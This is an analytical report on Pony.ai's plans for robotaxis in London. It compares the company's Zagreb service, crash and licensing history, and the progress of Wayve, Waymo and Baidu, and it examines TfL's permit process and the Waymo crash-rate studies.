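The Zagreb service opened on 8 April 2026. Anyone could book a ride on Verne's app between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m., in an area of about 90 square kilometres including the wider city centre and the airport (*Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service*). The area is slightly smaller than Westminster, Camden, Islington, Hackney and Tower Hamlets combined. The hours exclude late evenings, when many Londoners want a taxi and some passengers are drunk.

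Verne started with ten cars, according to EVwire, a news site on electric vehicles. The Next Web's *Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service is live in Zagreb* (2026) reported at the time that each had a safety driver. A licensed operator was still on board when the cars appeared on Uber's app in August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Uber, Verne and Ponyai. launch autonomous rides in Zagreb*.

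On 10 September Pony.ai and Verne began carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, on a 22-kilometre route between Verne's headquarters, a business district and the airport. According to EVwire, Verne has replaced the front passenger seat in these cars with a large display and a touchscreen for managing the ride. Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, wrote that passengers book the rides through Uber. The companies' release describes them as test rides for invited passengers. Both accounts could be right if the invited passengers use the app, but members of the public cannot order a ride. A Croatian report, *Verne i Pony.ai započeli potpuno autonomne testne vožnje robotaksijem u Zagrebu* (2026), also noted that the rides were not yet commercial.

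The partners planned to extend the driverless routes to the whole service area over the following months. In mid-November Pony.ai was still describing a trial for invited passengers, so ordinary paid rides in Zagreb almost certainly still have a safety driver.

By 10 September the fleet had covered more than 200,000 kilometres and completed "several thousand" customer rides, with an average passenger rating of 4.7 out of 5. If it completed 5,000 rides and stayed at ten cars, each car drove about 130 kilometres a day but made only three trips, against 23 for a Gen-7 car in Guangzhou. If the average trip was also ten kilometres long, passengers were on board for only a quarter of the distance, and the rest was testing or driving empty. The service was modest and ran alongside a large test programme, which is reasonable for a first year but gives little idea of what Londoners would pay or how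 often they would ride. Neither the September release nor the November filing includes fares or income for Zagreb.

The November filing again gives the distance as more than 200,000 kilometres, this time up to 31 October. At the earlier pace, the cars would have reached about 266,000 kilometres by then. Either Pony.ai rounds its figures down substantially or the cars drove less in the autumn.

EVwire watched a video of one trip with Verne's chief executive, Marko Pejković, and a safety driver. The car obeyed the traffic lights and left space for a cyclist at a junction, but it once slowed to 40 kilometres an hour where it should have slowed only to 70. The safety driver reported the error, and Pejković said that faults like this "take a very long time to fix". The fault matters because a car that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind, and it occurred on a trip that the company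 was happy to have filmed. Pejković also confirmed that remote staff cannot take over the driving, which matches what British rules will require.

Zagreb's approval has no legal force elsewhere. Popa explained that Croatia cleared the driverless rides under its national rules, and that the only EU-wide approval for fully automated cars is limited to 1,500 cars a year. Britain is outside that system, but the limit could slow the wider European plan if the two unnamed cities are in the EU.

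Pony.ai's other European tests are less relevant to London. In June 2026 it began a pilot in Luxembourg with Bolt and Stellantis, using vehicles based on the Peugeot e-Traveller, a passenger van. newmobility.news' *Pony.ai and Uber plan over 2,000 robotaxis in Europe* describes removing the safety drivers as a long-term goal. The van is not one of the three Gen-7 models, so even good results would not show how a Gen-7 car behaves in London.

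### A recall, a fire and a licensing freeze

Pony.ai's best-documented crash happened in Fremont, California, in October 2021, when a driverless test car changed lanes and hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Nobody was hurt, and no other road user was involved. The state suspended the company's permit for driverless tests. Pony.ai concluded that a software fault caused the crash and corrected it in three cars. It also filed a recall at the request of the federal road safety regulator, which closed its review in January 2025. In May 2022 California also withdrew the permit for tests with safety drivers, because Pony.ai had failed to monitor their driving records.

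The second of these actions still matters for London because the safety driver is the main protection during supervised testing, and Pony.ai had neglected a basic check on the people doing that job. It has had more than four years to improve, but TfL or the police could still reasonably ask how it chooses and monitors its safety drivers in Britain.

On 13 May 2025 a Pony.ai robotaxi caught fire in Beijing. The company told Reuters that the car was driving without anyone on board when it detected an "abnormal status" and made an emergency stop. Staff arrived within two minutes of receiving the alert, and the fire broke out while they were dealing with the car. There had been no collision, and nobody was injured. Pony.ai said it was investigating the cause.

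Accounts of what followed conflict. eMobility+'s *Pony.ai’s Robotaxi Fire Triggers Regulatory Setbacks and Market Jitters Amid Safety Scrutiny* (2025) described the suspension of service in Beijing as voluntary. IPS News' *Pony.ai Vehicle Fire Triggers Regulatory Suspension in Beijing China* (2025) cited unnamed sources who said local authorities had ordered it. Neither source is strong, and a company may well suspend service voluntarily after a call from an official. Pony.ai was running driverless cars in Beijing again by November.

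No official finding on the cause of the fire seems to be public. OECD's *Pony.ai Robotaxi Fire Incident in Beijing* (2025) is an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, not an investigation. The car was almost certainly from an earlier generation, because Gen-7 cars had not yet begun road tests. It is impossible to tell whether the same fault could occur in a Gen-7 car without knowing whether the fire started in the driving kit or the battery, or was caused by something the staff did. The timing is useful to London firefighters because the car became dangerous after it had stopped safely, when the people next to it were the company's own staff.

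By early May 2026 China had stopped issuing new robotaxi licences across the industry because of a glitch (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*), so the freeze is not evidence of a fault in Pony.ai's cars. Pony.ai had newly licensed cars in Pudong by November, so licensing had apparently resumed, unless those permits dated from before the freeze. The company's growth can still depend on other companies' mistakes, and a serious crash by any robotaxi in London could delay Pony.ai's permit there.

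Public reports do not appear to include any death or serious injury caused by a Pony.ai robotaxi, which is mildly reassuring given 40 million driverless kilometres. But news coverage is a poor substitute for a complete list of crashes, especially in China, where the foreign press rarely reports minor ones.

### How the roads compare with London's

When Pony.ai announced its London plan, Peng called the city's traffic some of the most challenging in the world. He argued that the company's experience in Beijing, Guangzhou and Shenzhen had prepared it for London. The Chinese financial site 金融界 carried his statement in *小马智行Robotaxi即将落地伦敦，欧洲五城2000+辆计划持续提速* (2026). The table sets out the main differences.

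| | Large Chinese cities | Zagreb | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic side | Right | Right | Left |
| Streets | Wide in newer districts, tighter in old centres | Broad avenues, a central grid with trams, a small medieval core | Many two-way streets with room for one car between parked ones |
| Cyclists and pedestrians | Huge numbers of electric bikes, often in their own lanes | Fewer cyclists, many of them on paths | Cyclists in the traffic; pedestrians may cross almost anywhere |
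| Weather | Tropical downpours in the south, snow in Beijing | Hot summers, fog and snow in winter | Frequent light rain, long winter nights |
| Rules | Turning right on red usually allowed | Priority to the right at unmarked junctions | No turning on red; no fixed priority at unmarked junctions |

Pony.ai's experience of rain should carry over well to London. Guangzhou gets about three times as much rain in a year, much of it in storms heavier than most Londoners ever see. Its experience of low sun should carry over less well. At noon in late December, the sun is about 15 degrees above the horizon in London, compared with 27 in Beijing and 43 in Guangzhou. A car driving south in London can therefore have the sun in its cameras for most of a short winter day, and wet roads add reflections.

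Pony.ai's cars have also driven extensively around two-wheeled traffic. Delivery riders in Shenzhen cut across junctions and sometimes ride against the traffic, so the software must already handle riders who break the rules. London cyclists pose a narrower problem because they pass slow vehicles on both sides and gather in front of them at red lights. A car trained where most bikes have their own lane may leave too little room for cyclists to do this, or wait too long for a gap.

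Pony.ai's record is weakest on streets where drivers have to negotiate with each other. On a wide road in Nansha, other drivers can go round a robotaxi that slows down because it is uncertain. In the Whitechapel street from the earlier example, it would block the van, and the van would block everyone behind. Pony.ai stresses that it has operated in central Zagreb, including the old town, from the first day. That is better preparation for such streets than Pudong, but ten cars with safety drivers can have had only limited experience of these encounters, and nobody has published how often the safety drivers had to intervene.

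Driving on the left is probably the easiest difference to overcome, since Pony.ai has already done so in Singapore, where it tested in 2025 and began operating in March 2026. Engineers can also write down and test the Highway Code's rules. Informal habits, such as who reverses when two cars meet, are harder.

Pony.ai's record is strongest in the work that does not depend on local streets. By running driverless cars in four big cities, it has learned how to keep sensors clean, staff an operations centre, fetch stranded cars and update the software on a large fleet. A newcomer with 20 cars would have little of this knowledge, even if its software were excellent. In Zagreb, Pony.ai has also shown that it can pass some of this knowledge on to a foreign partner and satisfy a European government. It has not yet shown that a fleet in Europe can be busy, driverless and open to the public at the same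 time.

### Figures that outsiders cannot check

Pony.ai does not appear to publish a list of its crashes in China or Zagreb. The November filing states that its safety record keeps improving but gives no crash rate. To assess that claim, an outsider would need both the number and severity of collisions and the distance driven in the same city with and without a safety driver, since neither means much alone.

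A clean record in Zagreb would not distinguish a good system from a mediocre one, because the distance driven there is too short. British police record roughly one injury collision for every five million kilometres that vehicles travel. At that rate, an average driver would have only about a 4% chance of an injury collision in 200,000 kilometres, but would have about eight in 40 million. China's driverless distance is therefore large enough for the missing counts to give a rough injury rate, though they would need adjusting for the roads and for how completely Chinese police record minor injuries.

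Insurance premiums are the closest thing to an outside check on Pony.ai's record, because insurers see the claims and lose money if they misjudge the risk. In 2025, insuring a Gen-7 car cost about half as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, before the premium fell to the 40% mentioned earlier. This is decent evidence that the cars cost insurers less, but weaker evidence about injuries, because a premium also reflects repair prices, the size of the customer and the insurer's wish to enter a new market. The insurers have not published the claims behind the premium.

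According to Longport, Pony.ai's finance chief, Wang, argued that distance per intervention no longer means anything at Level 4, because there is no driver to intervene, and that the ratio of remote assistants to cars matters more. He is right about driverless cars in Shenzhen. But the cars carrying paying passengers in Zagreb have safety drivers, as will all the cars in early testing in London, and takeovers still happen in such cars. The ratio he prefers mostly measures labour costs. One assistant might cover 30 cars because the cars rarely need help, or because they wait a long time for it. More useful figures would include requests for help per thousand kilometres, the time taken to answer them, and the number of times a car stopped in a live traffic lane.

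Pony.ai has worked under stricter disclosure rules before. California required it to report each collision and file a yearly count of safety-driver takeovers, and the state published those reports. They cover older cars on wide American roads, so they are of little use for judging Gen-7 in London, but they do show that a company can release such data and stay in business. Safety drivers in Zagreb already report errors as they happen, as the one in the video did when the car braked needlessly, so the partners could probably publish a monthly count of takeovers with very little extra work.

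## What other self-driving cars have shown on London's streets

Three other companies had self-driving cars on London's streets before Pony.ai announced its plan. Wayve carries Uber's passengers with a licensed driver in every car, while Waymo and Baidu are still testing without passengers. None of them has a driverless service there yet. Their progress is the best guide to how long Pony.ai might take.

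### Fifteen cars on Uber's app

In April 2026, TfL warned that no existing autonomous vehicle met its standards for carrying paying passengers, as Stonham (2026) reported in *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London*. Just over three months later, it granted private hire licences to a small fleet of electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es that use Wayve's software. The cars have added camera pods on the roof and mirrors and some small radar units, according to Ingham (2026) in *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*. Uber said inspectors had confirmed that the cars met all of TfL's policy and safety standards.

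It is unclear what changed between April and August. The simplest explanation is that a car with a fully responsible driver counts as a minicab for licensing purposes, even with its unusual equipment, and TfL has long experience of inspecting minicabs. The approval covers up to 15 cars for one year, so it will run out around August 2027 unless TfL renews it.

Paid rides began on 3 September. Sandle (2026) reported in *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* that fewer than 20 cars would be available. Kersley (2026) counted 12 in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, on an app that also has 45,000 licensed drivers. Both counts are consistent with the 15 licences, since some cars may have been off the road.

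A rider can't order one of these cars directly. Uber (2026) explained that someone who requests an UberX, Uber Comfort or Uber Electric may get a Wayve car at no extra cost, and can switch to an ordinary car before the Wayve car arrives. The woman at King's Cross could improve her chances by opting in under Ride Preferences in the app. If she got a Wayve car, she would unlock it and start the trip with her phone. The cars go anywhere in London except the airports, according to CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026).

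More than 140,000 Londoners had opted in by the launch. At 15 trips per car per day, the 15 cars would need about 20 months to give each person one ride. Many people are curious, but opting in is free, so the number doesn't show much about how many would use a robotaxi regularly.

Every car has a licensed driver at the wheel because private hire law requires one. Neither the driver's presence nor TfL's licence therefore shows whether the car could drive without one. By early December, there were no reports that Uber and Wayve had removed the drivers or added to the original 15 cars.

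### What reporters saw

At least two news organisations saw the cars at work in Westminster on 1 September, before the public could book them. A New York Times reporter, whose article The Irish Times republished, rode past Westminster Abbey and the Houses of Parliament. The driver kept his hands on his lap at every turn and at pedestrian crossings and roadworks. A photograph in Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a driver that day with his hands held ready to intervene. The Next Web's *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May* reports that Olivia Solon of Bloomberg, who rode on a wet morning that week, also described hands hovering over the wheel.

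A driver whose hands are already near the wheel can take over faster, and may also do so more often.

Arise News' *Uber, Wayve Launch London’s First Robotaxi Service* relayed an account of the most informative ride, taken by the first British journalist to travel as a paying customer. The car coped with traffic near a demonstration outside Parliament, with roadworks, and with a cyclist who waved it forward at a mini roundabout. Then, on a narrow side road, the rear doors of a parked van appeared to swing open. The car braked sharply and sounded an alarm, and the safety driver took control.

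Wayve said that the driver had chosen to intervene and that it was confident the system would have handled the situation. The company may be right, since braking for a door that might hit the car is sensible and a cautious driver will sometimes take over when there is no need. Wayve can replay the recording in simulation to find out what the software would have done next, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account.

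A reporter for The Verge found an earlier ride mostly reassuring. The car eased between parked cars and delivery vehicles and slowed for couriers on electric bikes who cut in front of it. The reporter thought it handled the city far better than expected, but found the ride less smooth than a Waymo ride in San Francisco.

Accounts from people outside the cars are less favourable. A taxi driver described two autonomous cars stuck face to face near Tower Bridge, but did not say whose they were. Caroline Russell, who chairs the London Assembly Transport Committee, wrote that it had heard about hesitant cars and unexpected manoeuvres that caused risk. A bus driver behind a car that waits ten seconds too long will notice the delay, even if the car's passenger hardly does.

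### Why a few rides cannot measure safety

If ten reporters took one ride each, their articles would read much the same whether the software was excellent or far too dangerous to use. Suppose that without a safety driver it would injure someone once every 2,000 trips. Fifteen cars making 15 trips each a day would then injure someone about every nine days, but there would be a 99.5% chance that none of the ten reporters saw an injury.

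Reporters' rides are better at revealing common faults than rare ones. If the software needed help on one trip in five, ten reporters would have about an 89% chance of seeing at least one takeover. The rides so far are therefore decent evidence that Wayve's cars can cross central London without constant help. They also suggest the cars sometimes brake harder than a passenger would like.

Launch-week rides are also a poor sample of London driving. The reported ones were concentrated around Westminster in early September, when the companies and drivers were being especially careful, so they are little guide to how the cars would handle Whitechapel on a December night. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, gave the example of an approaching ambulance. Human drivers may mount the kerb to let it pass, which is not strictly legal, and a short demonstration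 is unlikely to include that situation.

Even the whole trial will be too small to show how the cars compare with human drivers on injuries. Fifteen cars driving 150 kilometres a day would cover about 820,000 kilometres in a year. At the national rate used earlier for Zagreb, an average human driver would have about a 15% chance of an injury collision over that distance, so a year without one would be unsurprising.

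Takeovers happen more often, so a record of them would be more useful, as long as it gave the reason for each one and the type of street. Uber and Wayve do not appear to have published any of this for London. Wayve has good reason to keep such a record even if it never publishes it, because a permit application would depend heavily on it.

### Waymo's slipping timetable

Waymo (2025) said in October 2025 that it intended to offer rides in London "with no human behind the wheel" in 2026, with a company called Moove looking after the cars. In January, Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026) reported that Waymo planned a pilot in April and a public service from as early as September. Those dates depended on the government changing the regulations.

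Waymo (2026) announced on 14 April that its software had begun driving in London with trained specialists behind the wheel. Its staff had already driven tens of thousands of miles there manually, and engineers had used the recordings to train the software in a simulated London. A photograph in Stonham's article shows a left-hand-drive Waymo Jaguar in the City in March, so the company evidently considered left-hand drive good enough for early work.

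Waymo had not launched a public service by the end of September. Browning reported that by 8 October it was working towards launching a driverless one by the end of the year. Waymo had also said it did not intend to launch with a human at the wheel, which rules out the private hire route that Uber and Wayve took.

Waymo will almost certainly miss this target too. No report of a permit had appeared by 5 December. If the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency had asked TfL for consent that day, TfL would have had until 15 January to answer. TfL could reply sooner, but it has shown no sign of doing so.

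This is discouraging for Pony.ai because Waymo has more to show regulators than most applicants. Waymo already runs driverless services in 14 American cities, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*, and its software had been driving cars in London for almost eight months by early December. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told CBS News that London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco, and more than ten times the roadworks. He has an interest in making London sound hard to drive in, since his company trained its software there, but American experience alone isn't enough.

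### Baidu's tests in Brent

Baidu's robotaxi business, Apollo Go, is the closest precedent for Pony.ai, because it also brings Chinese software to London through a ride-hailing partner. On 28 July it began testing in the north-west London borough of Brent with Freenow, a taxi app owned by the American company Lyft. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported that safety operators were on board and that the companies expected public rides in 2027. The companies did not say whether those rides would be driverless.

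Baidu also demonstrated its RT6 robotaxi in London on 22 October, though no passenger rides had been reported by early December. The tests still show that political objections to Chinese systems have not kept them off London's roads while a person supervises, but they don't show how ministers would respond to an application to run the cars without a supervisor.

In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Baidu was teaming up with both Uber and Lyft for the London pilot, but the autumn reports mention only Lyft. Uber may have dropped or postponed the plan, or it may have had nothing new to announce, but Pony.ai can't assume that it will remain Uber's only Chinese supplier in the city.

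### No applications and no guidance

According to The Next Web, no company had completed even the first stage of London's permit process by early September. By mid-October none had formally started it. Wright (2026) reported in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* that Wayve, Waymo and the Freenow partnership had not yet applied to the agency.

This seems to conflict with an earlier statement by techUK (2026), a trade body whose members include self-driving companies. It said on 24 July that services would arrive that year, pending TfL's approval of "the pilot applications now under consideration". It was most likely referring loosely to the discussions that companies must have with the agencies before they apply. Wright's account is later and more specific, and it fits the fact that no permit has followed.

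No application was reported between mid-October and 5 December. The agency doesn't necessarily announce applications when they arrive, so one could be under review. But Uber and Waymo would both have had reason to publicise a significant step, and neither appears to have done so.

TfL's guidance on how it will decide whether to consent is also missing. In July, Wright wrote in *How will ‘robotaxis’ work in London?* that he expected it "shortly". By October TfL had given the Assembly committee no date, and no published version could be found by 5 December. TfL's 2025 policy on automated vehicles sets out its general approach, but an applicant could not work out from it, for example, how many cars TfL would accept or where it would let them stop.

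### Who or what is holding things up

TfL has not published its guidance, so companies don't know what it will require. But by mid-October they had not applied either, so TfL had no request to refuse or delay. Sandle's launch-day report for Reuters listed delays at TfL among the remaining barriers. Christina Calderato, TfL's director of strategy, responded to such criticism by saying that TfL was "not holding up any decision" and was "taking time to get it right".

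Calderato's reply is technically correct but incomplete. Companies can apply without guidance from TfL, and if TfL didn't answer a formal request, that would count as consent, so TfL can't legally block a service by not publishing its guidance. But it can refuse consent, and a company that has spent millions preparing for London would rather know the criteria before it risks a refusal.

TfL also has a reason to take its time over the guidance. Calderato told the Assembly committee that TfL would have "no further ongoing role" once the cars were in service, so the guidance and the talks based on it are TfL's best chance to influence them.

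Politicians were cautious too. In April the deputy mayor for transport, Seb Dance, called the opportunities from autonomous vehicles "unproven", according to OnLondon's *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord*. In August, Russell said she did not expect TfL to consent to driverless services at that stage, because her committee still had many questions about protecting passengers.

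Other explanations come from anonymous sources. Kersley wrote that some had told the Financial Times that TfL was to blame for refusing to produce the guidelines. After two weeks of interviews, including with current and former TfL insiders, he described a more complicated story of infighting at TfL, technical limits and a Green Party power struggle at City Hall. These accounts may well be partly right, but people inside a dispute often have reasons to blame someone else, and readers can't weigh those reasons without knowing who the people are.

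The change of prime minister may also have slowed things down. Keir Starmer's government was enthusiastic about robotaxis, but according to Wright, Andy Burnham's team seems to have been uneasy about the pace. Burnham had taken no public position when the Wayve service opened, but his transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, called the launch a major milestone.

The lack of guidance probably explains much of Waymo's delay, since Waymo has run driverless cars elsewhere for years. It is a weaker explanation for Wayve, which has no comparable driverless service and may need more evidence from its supervised cars before it applies. The lack of guidance hardly matters yet for Pony.ai, which has not reported its first London test and so has no application to delay.

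### Pony.ai's place in the queue

The order in which the companies began work in London gives a rough idea of when each will be ready. But there is no official queue for permits, so the agency could assess Pony.ai's application before Waymo's if Pony.ai applied first.

| Company | Tests in London | Passengers by 5 December 2026 | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve, with Uber | Training on London roads since 2018 | Yes, with licensed drivers | Driverless service, no date |
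| Waymo | Driving by software since April 2026 | None reported | Driverless service by the end of 2026 |
| Baidu, with Lyft | Since July 2026, with safety operators | None reported | Public rides in 2027 |
| Pony.ai, with Uber | No start reported | None | No date for passenger rides |

Pony.ai is fourth on this measure, more than four months behind Baidu. Waymo took six months to get from its announcement to supervised driving by software, then went at least eight more months without carrying passengers. At that pace, Pony.ai would still have no passengers in early December 2027. It could move faster, because Waymo spent part of that time waiting for rules that now exist, and a later applicant can learn from what TfL demands of the first.

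Supervised rides are the most realistic next step. The Wayve licences give Pony.ai a precedent, though TfL would have to inspect the company's cars separately. If testing begins early in 2027 and goes well, Uber could plausibly offer supervised rides in the second half of that year.

A driverless service is probably further off. The earlier example had Pony.ai opening one in mid-November 2027, but it assumed that the agencies and TfL would be ready to process an application as soon as the evidence was ready. With no guidance and no completed application to learn from, 2028 now looks more likely. Analysts mentioned in the New York Times report thought that even the cars already in London might not be deployed more widely until 2027 or 2028. Khastgir also argued, in the University of Warwick's *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides* (2026), that nobody should "simply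 arrive in London and deploy" the technology.

Arriving late could hurt Pony.ai more if TfL limits the number of robotaxis in London. Companies already operating would then ask to keep or expand their fleets, and Pony.ai would have to ask for whatever was left. Without a limit, arriving fourth would mainly mean less publicity and fewer early customers.

### What Uber gains from two suppliers

Working with both Wayve and Pony.ai mainly protects Uber if one of them fails. Wayve has a head start, a licensed fleet and political goodwill. In May it signed an agreement with the Department for Business and Trade on bringing automated vehicles into commercial use. Pony.ai has far more experience of running cars without drivers. Waymo plans to take bookings through its own app, so Uber needs at least one of its partners to succeed to compete with Waymo.

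Peng welcomed competing with Wayve, telling Browning that London was a huge market and "competition is great". He may be less positive if Uber uses that rivalry to bargain over the next contract.

The Wayve service shows that Uber will sometimes pay for cars itself. The Next Web reported that Uber owns and operates the Mach-Es, while Wayve supplies the software. Under the earlier assumptions about fares and costs, 15 cars with safety drivers would lose Uber about £1.3 million a year, after counting the commission it keeps. That is trivial for Uber, which could easily buy 15 Pony.ai cars on the same terms. But the Wayve trial is no evidence that Uber would buy 400, which would be a much bigger decision.

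Comparing the two systems fairly will be difficult. If Uber's app sends Pony.ai's cars along wide roads in outer London and Wayve's through Soho, how often safety drivers take over will depend more on the streets than on the software. Uber would have to give both fleets similar trips at similar hours and the same rules for when a safety driver should take over. It has the data to do this, but it also invested in both companies, so either supplier might reasonably ask for an independent check of the results.

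Uber also risks being blamed for mistakes made by either Wayve or Pony.ai. A passenger hurt in a Pony.ai car would have booked it through Uber, and many people would not distinguish it from a Wayve car. If TfL or the government responded by tightening the rules for everyone, Wayve's service would suffer too. Security concerns about Pony.ai could also spread to Wayve. Uber has so far been able to present its London robotaxis as a British project, but adding Pony.ai to the app means it will also have to defend working with a Chinese company.

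If both fleets grow, Pony.ai's cars may struggle to get the 12 trips a day they needed to make any money in the earlier example. Wayve would have that problem too, but it depends less on London fares because it also sells software for private cars. Uber's head of autonomous mobility, Sarfraz Maredia, expects human drivers to remain on the London app "for a long time to come", so the two fleets will also compete with them.

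## Crash studies and what they can say about London

No robotaxi company has driven far enough in London for its crash record there to show much about safety. The evidence that driverless cars are safe therefore comes mostly from the United States, and mostly from Waymo, which publishes how far its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's record is very good, but it is less clear what that implies for a different company's cars on London streets.

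### Three sets of figures on Waymo

Since 2021 the American road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes, including minor ones, that involve automated driving systems. Waymo's researchers compare the company's reports with police-recorded crashes of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo keeps the results on a public page, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

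Over that distance, Waymo's cars had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while average human drivers would be expected to have about 58. Waymo's cars had 183 crashes with any reported injury, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers. These counts include crashes that were another driver's fault and injuries to people outside the Waymo car.

The method has been peer reviewed. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and other Waymo researchers applied it to the first 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The reduction had grown to 92% by 170 million miles and is now 95%. Better software may explain the rise, but there have been so few of these crashes that it could also be chance.

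The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted insurance claims instead of crashes. Its second study covered 25.3 million miles and found nine claims against Waymo for property damage and two for injuries, compared with about 78 and 26 expected from human drivers in the same postal areas. Liability claims partly reflect who was to blame, since an insurer normally pays other people only when its own customer was at fault.

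The third study is the most independent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published it in July 2026. Its researchers read reports of 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

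| Source and funder | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Outcome | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Police-recorded crashes in the same areas, without motorways | Serious injury or death | 95% (85–99%) |
| | | | Any injury | 82% (79–85%) |
| | | | Airbag opens in any vehicle | 82% (77–85%) |
| Swiss Re, with Waymo | 25.3 million | Liability claims in the same postal areas | Injury claim | 92% (72–99%) |
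| | | | Property damage claim | 88% (78–95%) |
| IIHS, funded by insurers | About 50 million | Police-recorded crashes in the same areas | Crash worth reporting to police | 68% (60–76%) |

The ranges in the table reflect chance variation in the number of crashes or claims. They are calculated as if the human rate were exact, so they don't account for a badly chosen benchmark. Even the smallest reduction in the table, 60%, would be unusually large for any other safety measure.

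All three studies rely on Waymo's mileage figures, and two also rely on its crash reports. Waymo is unlikely to have hidden crashes on a large scale, because the regulator can punish a company that hides one, and passengers, other drivers and police would often know about a serious one. IIHS is also not fully independent of Waymo, whose page lists it as a research partner. But its researchers judged each crash themselves and still found a large benefit.

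### How a benchmark can mislead

Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a benchmark that includes them makes human drivers look safer than they are in town. Waymo leaves motorways out of its benchmark. The IIHS comparison apparently includes them for human drivers, although Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study, so it probably understates Waymo's reduction in crashes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that motorways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. If they also carried 40% of the miles, the human rate on other roads would be about 5.3 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 76% instead of 68%.

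Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't yet adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage comes as a yearly average.

Under-reporting of human drivers' crashes, by contrast, makes robotaxis look worse by comparison if nobody corrects for it. Robotaxi companies have to report scrapes that two human drivers would settle between themselves. Waymo's page cites an official estimate that American police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, and it raises the human benchmark to allow for this. The true share may be lower in some cities, but removing the correction altogether would cut the human rate from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

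The IIHS researchers avoided that correction by leaving minor crashes out of Waymo's count, which made the result depend on their judgement. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complained that data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. If the researchers had been too lenient and should have counted 128 crashes instead of 64, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than human drivers'.

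In San Francisco, Waymo's page gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes, the largest in any of its five areas, while IIHS found only 35% fewer reportable crashes of all kinds. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the lower figure might reflect inconsistent reporting. If a city's police seldom record crashes without injuries, human drivers there look safer in a count of all crashes but not in a count of injuries.

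A robotaxi is also a fairly new car, while the average human drives an older one with weaker brakes and fewer warning systems. Swiss Re tested whether this explained the difference by comparing Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were almost the same, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries, so most of the difference comes from the driving.

Robotaxis often travel empty, which could reduce injuries even if they crash just as often. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which they open fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is a good answer, though it applies less well to collisions with pedestrians, which often don't set off an airbag.

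Counting crashes without assigning blame makes front-to-rear collisions hard to interpret. Of the 183 injury crashes on Waymo's page, 88, or almost half, were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. For human drivers the share would be about one in six. IIHS found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The driver behind is usually at fault in law, but needless braking, like that of the car in Zagreb, may help to cause such a crash.

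Critics also object that these studies compare robotaxis with the average driver. A robotaxi pilot scheme in Britain has to match a competent and careful driver. Waymo says it can't compare its cars with such drivers because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also found no suitable public data on taxi drivers.

Researchers at Hunter College and Open Plans, a New York group that campaigns for streets with fewer cars, compared Waymo with the city's taxi and ride-hailing drivers. They found that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times as high, according to Witherite Law Group, an injury law firm with an interest in such findings. Waymo's own figures come from other cities, and New York's traffic is slow. If the researchers worked from as few serious crashes as Waymo's page lists, the result is also very uncertain. A fleet that averages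 two serious crashes would have three or more about a third of the time by chance. Still, the comparison with taxi and ride-hailing drivers matters most for Uber, because its robotaxis in London would mostly replace licensed drivers.

### The dispute at City Hall

Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, gave evidence to the London Assembly Transport Committee for its October report. The committee wrote that he had questioned the operators' "bold safety claims". *London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026) reports that Tumlin described trouble with emergency vehicles, and cars so cautious that they stopped in the middle of the road, unable to decide what to do next, and held up traffic.

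Earlier, in February 2026, Tumlin told BikePortland, a local news site in Oregon, that San Francisco received no data from Waymo and that the company was "not a collaborator" (*City Council cold on robotaxi bill as lawmakers set vote*). He wanted information on where cars pick people up, how they react to traffic officers, and how well they serve disabled passengers.

The operators Wayve, Waymo and Freenow answered the committee in person on 24 June. Newham Citizen's *Taxi drivers disrupt London Assembly inquiry into autonomous vehicles* described them promoting the safety of their cars while taxi drivers repeatedly interrupted. Waymo had already used its American crash figures to support its plans when it announced its London tests in April. It also lets anyone download its mileage and crash list and repeat the calculations, which few companies in any industry allow.

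Tumlin and Waymo can both be right, because they are talking about different data. Waymo's files cover crashes but not how often a car blocks a bus or makes a cyclist swerve, which a city also needs to know.

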